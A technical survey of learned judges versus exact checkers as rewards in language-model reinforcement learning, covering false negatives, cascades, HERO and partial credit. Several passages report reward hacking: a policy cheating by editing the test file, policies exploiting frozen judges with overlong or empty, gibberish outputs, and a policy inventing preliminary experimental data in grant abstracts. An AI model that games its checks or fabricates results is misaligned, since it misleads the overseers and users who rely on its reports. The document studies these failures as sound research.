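The developers suggest that uninformative groups may explain the chemistry result. The policy started with lower accuracy there than on the other tasks, so an exact checker would often have given all eight answers in a group a zero, while the judge could give them different scores. They observed nonzero advantages in substantially more groups with the judge than with the checker. This is weak evidence, because a judge's probabilities rarely tie, and GRPO produces advantages from the differences even when they are noise.

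On the arithmetic tasks, the judges tended to give lower scores to answers with larger relative errors, and this correlation was stronger for larger judges. On the chemistry task, where the developers measured error as the total number of atoms by which a formula was wrong, scores also fell as errors grew. However, every correct answer has an error of zero, so a judge that only separated right from wrong would also produce a negative correlation. Showing that the judges ranked wrong answers sensibly would require the correlation among wrong answers alone.

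Countdown-Code provides better evidence. The policies trained with a checker kept making larger errors than those trained with the best judges, even when they earned a similar reward. The judges apparently rewarded near misses. It is less clear whether this helped the policy solve more problems, because an expression that equals 55 may need completely different arithmetic to reach a target of 56.

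The result for the exact check multiplied by the judge's score is harder to reconcile with the developers' explanation. This reward gives zero to every wrong answer, so a group with no correct answers remains uninformative. Yet it reached 0.776 on the chemistry task, essentially the same as the 0.773 from a judge of equal size that could rank wrong answers.

The reward that produced the 0.776 should, after normalization, give nearly the same updates as the exact checker. Each chemistry question has one correct formula, so the judge's scores for correct answers can differ only through details such as the order of the elements or numerical noise. But the two runs ended 0.097 apart. The small differences among correct answers may have mattered, or two runs with equivalent rewards may end that far apart by chance. If chance explains the gap, it could also explain much of the judge's advantage,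 and only repeated runs could rule that out.

The top row of the table also limits the chemistry result. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same reference answers, with no reasoning, reached 0.945, far above every policy trained by reinforcement learning. So the judge clearly beat the checker on a task where neither was the best way to train the policy. On multiplication, fine-tuning got almost nothing right and reinforcement learning was clearly necessary, but the judge only matched the checker.

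### Controls that would separate the explanations

Replacing the exact checker with RAL's judge makes the reward both learned and graded. A program that gives partial credit would separate the two changes. On the chemistry task, it could award $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the number of atoms by which the formula is wrong. For ethanol, C₂H₆O would earn 1, C₂H₅O would earn 0.5, and C₃H₈O, with one carbon and two hydrogens too many, would earn 0.25. The developers had already computed $d$ to measure its correlation with the judge's scores, so this control would have needed little more than another training run.

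If a policy trained on that reward also reached about 0.82, graded scoring would be enough to explain the gain, and the judge would be unnecessary. If it stayed near 0.68, the judge's scores must contain useful information that an atom count does not. A graded program could also do worse than a binary one. *What Broke & Why* describes a graded reward that stayed at 0.50 while accuracy fell. On multiplication, Jha and Kumar's formula for numerical closeness could serve as the graded program, although in their own training run only about 12% of wrong answers earned more than 0.1.

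Another control would keep the binary reward but reduce the number of ties. Several of RAL's developers had already done this in an earlier project, which also supplied the data for the chemistry task. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained a 24-billion-parameter policy and found that tied groups, which are uninformative, could make up 90% of a batch. They kept a buffer of problems that had recently produced a mix of right and wrong answers, drew part of each batch from it, and removed a problem once its answers tied again. Discarding the tied groups and sampling replacements would have taken about ten times as many attempts. For one set of tasks, they also used an exact reward with partial credit, which gave half marks to a molecule that had the required formula but failed another requirement. Either change would have made the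 exact checker a stronger baseline for comparison with the judge.

### Two methods with smaller judges

Results from related methods fit the pattern that a judge no larger than the policy usually falls short of an exact checker. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method for learning from demonstrations alone, in which one model serves as both policy and judge. The judge sees the reference answer and the policy's answer, unlabeled, and reasons about them before either picking the one it believes is the reference or declaring a tie. The policy earns a reward of 1 if the judge picks its answer and a smaller reward for a tie. Without the tie option, the judge would have to guess between equally good answers, which would make the reward random.

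In a version of Countdown where four numbers must make 24, checking an expression is much easier than finding one. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 54.4% on this task with RARO and 57.7% with an exact checker, a difference small enough to be sampling error. On DeepMath, a collection of general mathematics problems, checking an answer can take as much work as solving the problem. A 7-billion-parameter policy reached 57.5% on DeepMath with RARO and 66.2% with the checker.

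Cai and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath. Accuracy fell from 41.3% to 36.9% when the judge received one answer at a time, and to 35.9% when it gave its verdict without reasoning. RAL's judge has both limitations. Its greater size, graded score and longer training may compensate for them, but no experiment has varied these factors separately across the two methods.

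VARL, the method in *Right in the Right Way*, multiplies the judge's score by an exact check, so the judge only chooses between outputs that pass. RAL's developers copied this design for the third row of the results table. In a bug-fixing experiment, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained only on unit tests learned to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to. When trained with VARL, it reached similar accuracy, about 65%, and its edits were close in size to those of human programmers.

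VARL also helped on a version of Countdown-Code in which a 3-billion-parameter policy had first trained on demonstrations, a tenth of which showed cheating by editing the test file. The policy cheated in more than 96% of its outputs with the programmed check alone but in only 1% with VARL, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. VARL probably helped because, once cheating became common in the policy's outputs, the judge learned to treat it as a sign that the policy had written the answer.

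When the researchers removed the exact check and kept only the judge, accuracy did not meaningfully improve on either task. Differences in training may explain why RAL succeeded on Countdown-Code. VARL's judge was the same size as its policy and trained for a single pass through the data, about 120 steps. RAL's best run lasted thousands of steps and used a judge 19 times the size of the policy. RAL's policy also rarely edited the test file, but its judge had the advantage of a prompt that stated whether the file had changed.

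### Frozen and co-trained judges

RAL's developers also applied the method to scientific writing, where no exact checker exists. They asked an 8-billion-parameter policy to write a plausible research abstract but didn't specify a subject. The 5,000 reference abstracts were all biomedical, so the policy could learn the intended subject only through its reward. They trained one policy with a 14-billion-parameter judge that kept learning, and another with Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial Anthropic model that stayed frozen. Haiku compared a generated abstract with a real one, and the policy received a reward of 1 if Haiku mistook the generated abstract for the real one. Haiku's prompt, unlike the policy's, stated that the real abstracts were medical and biomedical.

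The reward from Haiku rose steadily. By step 2,000, however, 125 of the 128 sampled abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, a subject outside the intended field. With the co-trained judge, nearly all abstracts became biomedical, and their variety dipped and then returned to about its original level.

The formula for the ideal judge shows why co-training discourages this sort of repetition. If one in a thousand reference abstracts were about oysters, but 98% of the policy's were, an ideal judge that knew only the topic would score an oyster abstract at about 0.001. It would score an abstract on a topic equally common in both sets at 0.5. But Haiku judged each pair with no record of earlier ones, so the hundredth oyster abstract could pass as a reference as easily as the first.

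Freezing was not the only difference between the two judges, though. Haiku was also a different model that compared pairs, gave a binary reward and had never trained on the reference abstracts. A cleaner comparison comes from Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They trained policies of 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer chat requests like GPT-5-Chat, a larger model from OpenAI, with a judge that learned to tell the two models' answers apart. In one version they trained the judge on the policy's outputs beforehand and then froze it. After about 300 steps the policy was exploiting it by writing excessively long responses of up to 1,300 tokens. With a co-trained judge, they saw no reward hacking over thousands of steps. (A later section describes frozen judges that accept wrong answers to school mathematics problems.)

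Co-training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When choosing which saved version of each policy to report, Ye and colleagues considered only those with responses of acceptable length. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) reports that responses grew much longer with the standard form of such training.

A co-trained judge can also forget how to recognize failures if it trains only on the policy's latest outputs. Failures that the policy has temporarily stopped producing drop out of the judge's training data, and the policy can later return to them. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) replaced half of each batch of judge training data with comparisons from earlier in training, using policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The judge's accuracy then fell below chance once instead of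 six times. A judge with below-chance accuracy scores the policy's own answers above the reference answers more often than not. The change also improved the policies' results by 1 to 2 percentage points. In RARO, removing the store of old answers lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 35.4%, a larger drop than removing any other part caused.

### Resemblance and truth

RAL's largest experiment included such a store of old outputs. The policy had 32 billion parameters and the judge had 235 billion. Given the title of a real grant from the US National Institutes of Health, the policy had to write the abstract. To test it, the developers showed evaluators a title with the real abstract and a generated one, and asked them to identify the generated one. The human evaluators all had a PhD in a biomedical field or were studying for one.

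The trained policy fooled these experts 55% of the time (±9 percentage points), so they did no better than guessing. Three leading commercial models fooled them 21–37% of the time. But the policy had already fooled the experts 44% of the time before training, and the 11-point increase could be chance if that earlier figure has a similar margin. Training had a much clearer effect on a panel of five language models, which the policy fooled in at most 4% of comparisons before training and about 35% after.

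The policy had only a title and no experimental data, so it invented some of the convincing details. In one abstract, on restoring stem cells in aged bone marrow, it wrote that the applicants had discovered that a gene called Zfp335 was critical in young stem cells, and it cited preliminary data that the gene worked poorly in old ones. In another, it described a treatment for kidney injury that had outperformed an experimental drug in mice. Both abstracts fooled all five language models and a majority of the experts.

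The reward encourages such inventions because it measures how much an answer resembles the references. Real applicants often report preliminary findings, so an abstract that cites some looks more authentic. The judge receives only the title and the text, so it cannot check whether anyone did the experiment.

A multiplication problem has only one right answer, so an answer is correct exactly when it matches the reference. Resemblance to the reference is a slightly worse test of correctness on Countdown-Code, where a problem can have many solutions. All the references for that task came from GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model. If GPT-5.5 always made 24 by writing 2 \* 3 \* 4, an ideal judge would give no reward to 4 \* (3 \* 2), which is just as correct. The judge's accuracy stayed above chance throughout training on this task, and the developers suggest that differences of this kind may be part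 of the reason.

For grant abstracts, they propose giving both the policy and the judge real research results. The judge could then compare an abstract's claims with the results, though it would still have to learn from the references that a mismatch matters.

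## Correct answers that exact checkers reject

The calculations about ties counted every failed check as a wrong answer. That is safe for the product of two integers, but in much of mathematics and science a correct answer can be written in many forms, and an exact checker accepts only some of them. A learned judge that accepts more of them may train a better policy, even if it gives no partial credit.

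### Why programs make this mistake

A typical checker for mathematics takes the final answer from the box where the policy was told to put it, removes differences in spacing and punctuation, and compares the result with the reference answer. The simplest checkers compare the two as strings. Better ones parse the notation into algebraic expressions and test whether these are equal.

Parsing can't always show that two answers are equivalent. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, describe a question whose reference answer is π/4 and a policy that answered 45°. The two match only because the question asks for an angle, and the checker doesn't use the question. Units cause the same problem, as with "3 hours" and "180 minutes". In another of their examples, the reference is the binomial coefficient $C_n^4$ and the policy wrote out its value, $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$.

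Some rejections come from typesetting or wording alone. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) found that a standard checker rejected −4in when the reference was −4ni with the i in upright type. It also rejected a correct infinite product because the policy used m instead of n as the index and the reference began with "The generating function is".

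Huang and colleagues measured how often exact checkers reject correct answers. They ran three widely used checkers on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to problems from four mathematics training sets, and later from a general science set. GPT-4o labelled the answers as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was about 98% or higher in all cases and above 99% in nearly all. The table gives recall, the share of correct answers that each checker accepted.

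| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (string matching) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math (parses notation) | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face (parses notation) | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The paper's headline recall of 86% is the string matcher's average over the four mathematics sets. The other two checkers average 92–93%, so a good parser avoids about half of the string matcher's false negatives in mathematics. In general science, even the best of the three checkers rejects 42% of correct answers.

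Recall also fell as the model giving the answers got stronger. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers tend to be more complicated. When a policy is good, even a small false negative rate can mean that a large share of the checker's rejections are mistakes. Suppose a policy answers 1,000 questions, gets 800 right, and is graded by a checker with 86% recall. The checker rejects 112 correct answers along with the 200 wrong ones, so 36% of its rejections are mistakes. If the policy got only 200 right, the same checker would wrongly reject 28 answers, about 3% of its rejections.

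In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that a checker had rejected, and had two other language models grade them again. Both graders called 38.5% correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found only one mistake. The paper's abstract describes this as 38% of all responses, but it is a share of the rejected ones. The most common cause of these mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then by differences of notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

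### What false negatives do to training

If a group contains both π/4 and 45°, and the checker accepts only π/4, the update trains the policy to write angles in radians. That does little harm and may reduce false negatives later. More is lost when the checker rejects the form of every correct answer in a group, because all the answers are then marked wrong and the group produces no update.

When Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on hard mathematics problems, the checker found no correct answer among the eight outputs for about 50% of prompts early in training, whereas their language-model graders found none for only 35%. So roughly three in ten of the groups that the checker rejected entirely contained a correct answer. A graded score that breaks ties within these groups may therefore be identifying correct answers rather than ranking wrong ones. The policy didn't learn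 to avoid the problem, and the checker wrongly rejected an average of about 20% of its outputs throughout the run.

### Letting a judge review the rejections

Since a checker's acceptances are nearly always right, a judge needs to review only its rejections. In this cascade, an answer gets a reward of 1 if either the checker or the judge accepts it. Huang and colleagues combined the Hugging Face checker with an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, prompted to compare each rejected answer with the reference. On their labeled DeepScaleR answers, the cascade raised recall from 93.5% to 96.8% and lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6%. For every 100 correct answers, it accepted about three more correct answers and one more wrong answer than the checker alone.

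They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on DeepScaleR. It averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks with the cascade, compared with 55.0 with the checker alone, and training took about a quarter longer. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a single run, so the 2.3-point gain is not a precise estimate. But a cascade with a different judge also beat the checker on Skywork-OR1 (60.6 against 58.7) and on the general science data (45.0% against 41.4% accuracy on a graduate-level science test).

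Xu and colleagues built a cascade around TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned on 159,000 labeled examples to answer only "True" or "False". It added 6% overhead to training. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 54.5% across four benchmarks when trained with the cascade and 51.8% when trained with the checker alone. Nearly all of the difference came from one benchmark, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues selected because their answers are hard to check. Accuracy there rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while the other three scores changed by about a point in either direction. They also chose training problems on which the checker was known to make mistakes, so the cascade had more to correct than it would in an ordinary training set.

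Both experiments compare one binary reward with another, so finer-grained scores can't explain the gains. The cascades trained better policies because they accepted more correct answers, which also left fewer groups in which every response scored zero.

### A more accurate judge that trained a worse policy

To improve their judge, Huang and colleagues next fine-tuned it on about 20,000 examples of its own reasoning that had ended in the right verdict. On answers that the checker had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. By these measures it should have been a better source of rewards.

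To see whether it was, they compared the training reward, which is the average reward the policy received, with an oracle reward, for which GPT-4o graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The two rewards stayed close together with the checker alone or with the original judge, but with the fine-tuned judge they separated after about 450 steps. The training reward rose sharply, while the oracle reward later fell steeply and the policy's benchmark scores collapsed. The best checkpoint before the collapse averaged 55.6, barely better than the checker's 55.0.

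The policy had stopped answering the questions. It now often produced a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long run of meaningless text. The checker couldn't block these outputs, because a cascade sends any answer the checker rejects to the judge.

Once the policy finds an empty output that the judge accepts, GRPO quickly makes it more common, because the only accepted output in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65. Huang and colleagues later tested the fine-tuned judge on empty symbols of this kind, and it accepted them 29.5% of the time. On any problem that the policy solves less often than that, writing a brace gets a higher average reward than trying to solve the problem.

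The same judge failed on the other two datasets. On Skywork-OR1, the policy trained with it scored 55.5, three points below the one trained with the checker. On general science, the policy scored 35.9%, slightly below its 36.4% before training.

Fine-tuning isn't necessarily the cause. The researchers also changed the judge's prompt when they fine-tuned it, adding the original question. And the judge behind the successful Skywork-OR1 and science runs was itself fine-tuned and wrote out its reasoning. Nor do static tests sort the safe judges from the unsafe ones: the original judge accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time and gibberish 20.8% of the time, twice the fine-tuned judge's rate for gibberish, yet no policy exploited it. (A later section takes up which of a judge's flaws a policy exploits.)

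Judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first were much harder to fool. Huang and colleagues call these judges, which are essentially classifiers, discriminative verifiers. Two of them, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, accepted empty symbols only 0.2% of the time and accepted none of the attack types reported in the main results more than 1.1% of the time. When the larger one was the judge in a cascade, the training and oracle rewards never differed by more than 0.004. The policy was still improving at the end of training, when it scored 21.7% on a competition mathematics test. The policy trained with the original cascade had reached 20.4%.

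The researchers suggest that text in an answer can steer a judge's written reasoning towards acceptance, whereas a classifier writes no reasoning. This is plausible, but the classifiers also had different training data, and only one was used in a training run. Their advantage may also be limited to comparing an answer with a known reference. In RARO, the judge had to work out which of two mathematical answers was better without knowing which was the reference, and removing its reasoning lowered the policy's accuracy.

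### Separating acceptance from grading

Replacing a binary checker with a judge's probability changes both which answers earn a reward and how finely they are scored. A third run, which uses the same judge's yes/no verdict as the reward, separates the two effects. The gain from the checker run to the yes/no run measures the effect of changing which answers are accepted, and any further gain from using the probability measures the effect of finer scoring.

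*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the study of school mathematics and college subjects described earlier, made this comparison on the college questions. With GRPO, the policy scored 22.6% using the exact checker, 25.0% using the judge's binary verdicts and 30.3% using its probabilities. Acceptance, the switch from the checker to binary verdicts, thus added 2.4 points, and grading, the switch from verdicts to probabilities, added 5.3. With the simpler algorithm REINFORCE, they added 3.1 and 3.9 points. This is the best evidence in this group of experiments that grading itself helps, but the size of the effect varies widely. When a 72-billion-parameter judge replaced the 7-billion-parameter one, grading added only 1.5 points with GRPO.

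The graded score probably helps here by making the reward less random, not by giving credit for partly correct answers. Su and colleagues define the binary reward as a verdict sampled from the judge's own probabilities, so a judge that gives an answer a 60% chance of being correct rewards it with a 1 six times in ten. The graded reward is 0.6 every time, which is the same on average. Grading can also soften false negatives. If the judge gives a correct answer a 40% chance of being right and a wrong one 1%, the binary rewards will usually both be 0, but the graded reward will be much higher for the correct answer.

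A judge's probabilities can be a poor reward if the judge has not been trained for the task. With one such 7-billion-parameter judge, the policy started at 15.0% and fell to 10.9% under REINFORCE and 0.3% under RLOO, but rose to 27.1% under GRPO. Su and colleagues suggest that small judges give correct answers probabilities that are too low. GRPO would correct for that because it rescales the scores within each group. But low scores alone should slow learning, not reverse it, so the two failed runs may also have involved reward hacking.

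As training data increased from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, the policy's accuracy fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the exact checker as the reward and rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the judge's probabilities. No run used the judge's binary verdicts, so this comparison can't show how much of the widening gap was due to the judge accepting answers that the checker rejects.

The judge helped less on tests whose answers are easy to match. Policies trained on the college questions with the judge's probabilities beat those trained with the checker by only 1.0 point on five mathematics benchmarks and 2.3 points on three general ones. TinyV's gains also came mostly on answers that are hard to check.

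Aggarwal and colleagues studied answers that are even harder to compare, namely equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions. They took 200 cases in which the checker and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference. Only the checker accepted the answer in half of the cases, and only o3 did in the other half. Human annotators agreed on 168 of the cases, and o3 matched their verdict in 94% of those.

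The checker also produced false positives there. The annotators found that 93 of the 168 answers did not match the reference, and the checker was right in only ten cases overall, so it must have accepted at least 83 wrong answers. The researchers chose equal numbers of both kinds of disagreement, so this doesn't show how common false positives are. But it suggests that the 99% precision measured on simpler answers may not hold for more complex ones.

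For training on such problems, Aggarwal and colleagues got their best results with a 120-billion-parameter judge. They treat a match as a yes/no question, so the judge's advantage over a checker would come from which answers it accepts. However, the same model was sometimes inconsistent when comparing answers in pairs. It matched the first answer with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third.

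### Ranking within the checker's verdicts

A cascade lets the judge overrule a rejection, but HERO, the hybrid reward from Tao and colleagues, does not. It keeps accepted and rejected outputs in separate groups and uses a reward model only to rank the outputs within each group. The reward model is not given a reference answer.

Their measurements on 750 answers to hard-to-check problems show why they didn't rely on either scorer alone. The best checker accepted 68% of correct answers and no wrong ones. The reward model, with a low threshold for acceptance, accepted 92% of correct answers but also 46% of wrong ones. $J$, the difference between the average rewards of correct and wrong answers, was 0.68 for the checker and 0.45 for the reward model.

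In this hypothetical example, the policy gives four answers to the question whose answer is π/4. The reward-model scores below are invented. HERO rescales the scores of rejected answers to run from −0.1 to 0.1 and those of accepted answers from 0.9 to 1.1, the ranges Tao and colleagues used for training data with hard-to-check answers.

| Answer | Checker | Reward-model score | HERO reward | Advantage with HERO | Advantage with checker alone |
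|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π/4, clear working | accepts | 5 | 1.1 | +1.18 | +1.00 |
| π/4, muddled working | accepts | 3 | 0.9 | +0.78 | +1.00 |
| 45° | rejects | 6 | 0.1 | −0.78 | −1.00 |
| π/3 | rejects | −2 | −0.1 | −1.18 | −1.00 |

The reward model gives 45° its highest score, but HERO still ranks it below both accepted answers. The update therefore still discourages a correct answer, though with an advantage of −0.78 instead of the −1.00 it would get from the checker alone. A cascade whose judge accepted 45° would give all three correct answers an advantage of +0.58 and π/3 an advantage of −1.73. VARL multiplies the judge's score by the checker's result, so it would give 45° a reward of zero whatever the judge's score.

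HERO can do more about a false negative when the checker rejects the whole group. Suppose the policy answers in degrees every time, with 45°, 60°, 30° and 40°, and the reward model scores these 6, 2, 0 and −2. The checker alone would produce no update. HERO's rewards are 0.1, 0, −0.05 and −0.1, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1.52, +0.17, −0.51 and −1.18. The correct answer, 45°, gets strong reinforcement, but only because the reward model ranked it first. If it had ranked 60° first, that answer would have received the +1.52. In one batch of training outputs, the reward model's ranking agreed well with the checker's verdicts in most groups that contained both accepted and rejected answers, but was close to random in 14% of those groups.

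Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on 2,000 problems of each type. Each cell in the table shows the policy's average accuracy on four benchmarks with easily checked answers, followed by its average on two with hard-to-check answers. Before reinforcement learning, these averages were 48.2 and 47.1.

| Training problems | Exact checker | Reward model | Binary judge | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
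| Easy to check | 58.3 / 57.1 | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.1 / 62.5 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 47.4 / 54.2 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 55.6 / 54.5 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Half of each | 56.1 / 58.9 | 55.1 / 54.0 | 58.0 / 63.3 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO has the highest score in every row. It also scored higher than the checker and the reward model in all three settings with a weaker 8-billion-parameter policy. But the binary judge, a 7-billion-parameter language model prompted to give a verdict, achieved much of the same improvement over the checker without graded scores. On the hard-to-check benchmarks, HERO gained 5.2 points over the checker with the mixed training problems, and the binary judge gained 4.4. With the easy training problems, HERO gained 9.2 points and the binary judge gained 5.4. The remaining difference might be due to the graded scores, though HERO also used a different judging model.

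Training with the reward model alone was unstable. On the hard-to-check problems, its average score rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps, while the policy's accuracy on one mathematics benchmark fell from about 75% to below 20%, and then to almost nothing. The scores in the table must therefore come from an earlier checkpoint. Taking a weighted average of the reward model's and the checker's scores did little or no better than using the checker alone, and Tao and colleagues report that this often makes training unstable.

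Another set of runs used the easy training problems and applied the reward model only to answers on one side of the checker's verdict (accepted or rejected). The results again cover easily checked benchmarks and one hard-to-check benchmark of 250 problems.

| Which answers the reward model ranked | Easily checked | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Accepted only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
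| Rejected only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Both | 62.0 | 73.2 |

Ranking the rejected answers helped more than ranking the accepted ones. Tao and colleagues conclude that a policy learns from distinctions among its errors, but the gain may come from false negatives, the correct answers that the checker rejected. False negatives can't explain the gains from ranking accepted answers, but those gains, 0.9 and 3.0 points, are small enough to be chance.

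Their labels for the training data don't settle the question either. They labeled a problem hard to check if a generated solution failed the checker, but a solution would also fail if it was wrong. A cleaner test would have a strong judge regrade the rejected answers, move the correct ones into the accepted group, and let the reward model rank only those still rejected. If HERO still beat a binary reward based on the same corrected verdicts, the ranking of wrong answers would explain the gain.

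## When partial credit slows learning or changes its goal

A graded reward can rank every wrong answer correctly and still train a policy more slowly than a pass/fail check. Partial credit makes the policy more likely to repeat an incomplete answer, and a common incomplete answer can displace a rare complete one. Partial credit also changes what earns reward, so a policy can keep raising its score by earning easy points without solving more problems.

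### How a mediocre answer crowds out the best one

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved that this delay can be arbitrarily long. Their model has one prompt and a fixed list of possible outputs. Each output $y$ has a logit, a number that sets its probability (probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the logits). When training maximizes the average reward, the logit changes at the rate

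$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,A(y)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability and $A(y)$ is its reward minus the policy's average reward, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. An output therefore gains from being common as well as from being good.

In one of their simulations, the best output has a reward of 1 and starts with a probability of 5%. A mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad outputs have rewards of −1 and probabilities of 15% each. The average reward is 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0, so each output's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its reward. The best output's logit rises at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre output's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, eight times as fast. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the best output becomes less likely at first.

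The bad outputs soon lose nearly all their probability to the mediocre one. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so the best output's advantage is only about 0.2. Its probability is also tiny, and the product of the two is so small that learning almost stops. This slowdown can't be predicted at the outset from Razin and colleagues' result about low reward variance, because the starting variance is high (0.82).

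Now suppose the reward wrongly gives the mediocre output −1. The average reward then starts at −0.90, so the best output has an advantage of 1.9 and the mediocre output has an advantage of −0.1. The policy moves straight to the best output and learns faster than it would with the true reward.

For any length of time, the theorem guarantees that training takes at least that much longer with the true reward than with the altered one if the best output starts out rare enough. The ratio between the two times that the proof guarantees grows slowly, however. If the best output starts with probability $p$, training takes at most on the order of $p^{-1}$ with the altered reward and at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ with the true one. The guaranteed ratio therefore grows as $p^{-1/13}$, so making the best output a million times rarer raises it less than threefold. This is a lower limit, so the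 actual delay may be longer.

The theorem also assumes that training on one output doesn't change the logits of the others, which isn't true of a language model. Shang and colleagues therefore studied outputs that share features. If the mediocre and best outputs have opposing features, the delay gets longer and the policy may never reach the best output. If their features are similar, the mediocre output doesn't necessarily hinder learning, and penalizing it can keep the policy from ever reaching the best one. Crediting a proof with one missing step may therefore help, because it probably resembles the complete proof, while a well-formatted guess may have little in common with a correct solution.

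When a learned judge gives a middling score to a common but worthless answer, that answer can likewise gain probability, even if the judge ranks every correct answer higher. Ranking accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, doesn't detect this. Shang and colleagues tried a variant that doesn't count a ranking error if the worse outputs still score below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, it usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

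### An experiment with two constraints

Shang and colleagues then tested partial credit with Qwen3-1.7B as the policy. They took 4,000 general requests and added the same two constraints to each, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the response met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

When the policy initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. With the binary reward, the policy learned both constraints in about half the runs and neither in the rest. When the policy started with similar success rates on the two constraints, both rewards tended to work well. Policies with 1 and 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

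Once every output meets the easier constraint, partial credit gives scores of 0.5 or 1, while the binary reward gives 0 or 1. GRPO's normalization removes this difference, so the two rewards become equivalent. Partial credit must have hurt learning earlier, when outputs that met only the easier constraint still scored higher than outputs that met neither. By the time the policy had learned the easier constraint, it presumably produced too few responses that met both constraints to learn from them.

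The researchers drew 96 outputs for each prompt, an unusually large group, which helped the binary reward. If 1% of outputs met both constraints, 62% of groups that size would contain at least one success, compared with 8% of groups of eight.

With partial credit, the policy quickly learned both constraints in some other pairs, even though one started out much easier. The binary reward worked for some of those pairs and failed for others, often when the policy almost never met both constraints at the start. Shang and colleagues chose pairs to illustrate different behaviors, so the experiment doesn't show how often each outcome occurs.

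### Checklists reduce noise but reward failure

Partial credit can also reduce the noise from a judge's errors. Dash and colleagues, whose reward is the share of checklist requirements that a judge considers met, analyzed when several small verdicts are better than one overall verdict. If the errors are independent, the average of $K$ verdicts has a variance of at most $1/(4K)$, while a single yes/no verdict can have a variance as high as 1/4. Errors about the same response are probably correlated, which would make the benefit smaller.

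The cost is that a failed response still earns a reward for the items it meets. Write $\Delta$ for the share of items that a failed response meets, $p'$ for the share of met items that the judge accepts, and $q'$ for the share of unmet items that it rejects. The single overall verdict correctly rejects a share $q$ of failed responses, which is its specificity. For a failed response, the checklist is guaranteed to give an update at least as close to the ideal one, in mean squared error, if

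$$\big(1 - q' + (p'+q'-1)\,\Delta\big)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le 1 - q$$

The expression in the large brackets is the average reward for the failed response, which should receive zero. The right-hand side is the single verdict's squared error, because a wrong acceptance is off by 1 and happens with probability $1-q$.

If a checklist has four items, the judge is right about each item 90% of the time, and the overall verdict has a specificity of 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.2.

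| Items met by the failed response | Average reward | Left-hand side | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.07 | holds |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | holds |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.31 | fails |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.55 | fails |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a failure in the table only removes the guarantee. But the checklist is worse in the same two rows when the exact variance of 0.0225 is used instead of the limit of 0.0625. Adding items wouldn't solve the problem, because even with no noise, the condition fails once a failed response meets more than about 43% of the items.

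This analysis probably overstates the harm in GRPO because it subtracts the same fixed baseline from both rewards, whereas GRPO subtracts each group's own mean. If all eight responses in a group fail but each meets three of four items, they all earn about 0.7, and subtracting the mean cancels the undeserved credit. The analysis also treats any credit for an incomplete response as an error, even when learning could not start without it.

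The checklist reward worked well in practice. Dash and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 56,000 prompts, then tested the policy on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. The score rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with a 20-billion-parameter judge and to 85.0% with a 120-billion-parameter judge. With an exact checker it rose to 88.9%, so the larger judge produced about three quarters of the exact checker's gain.

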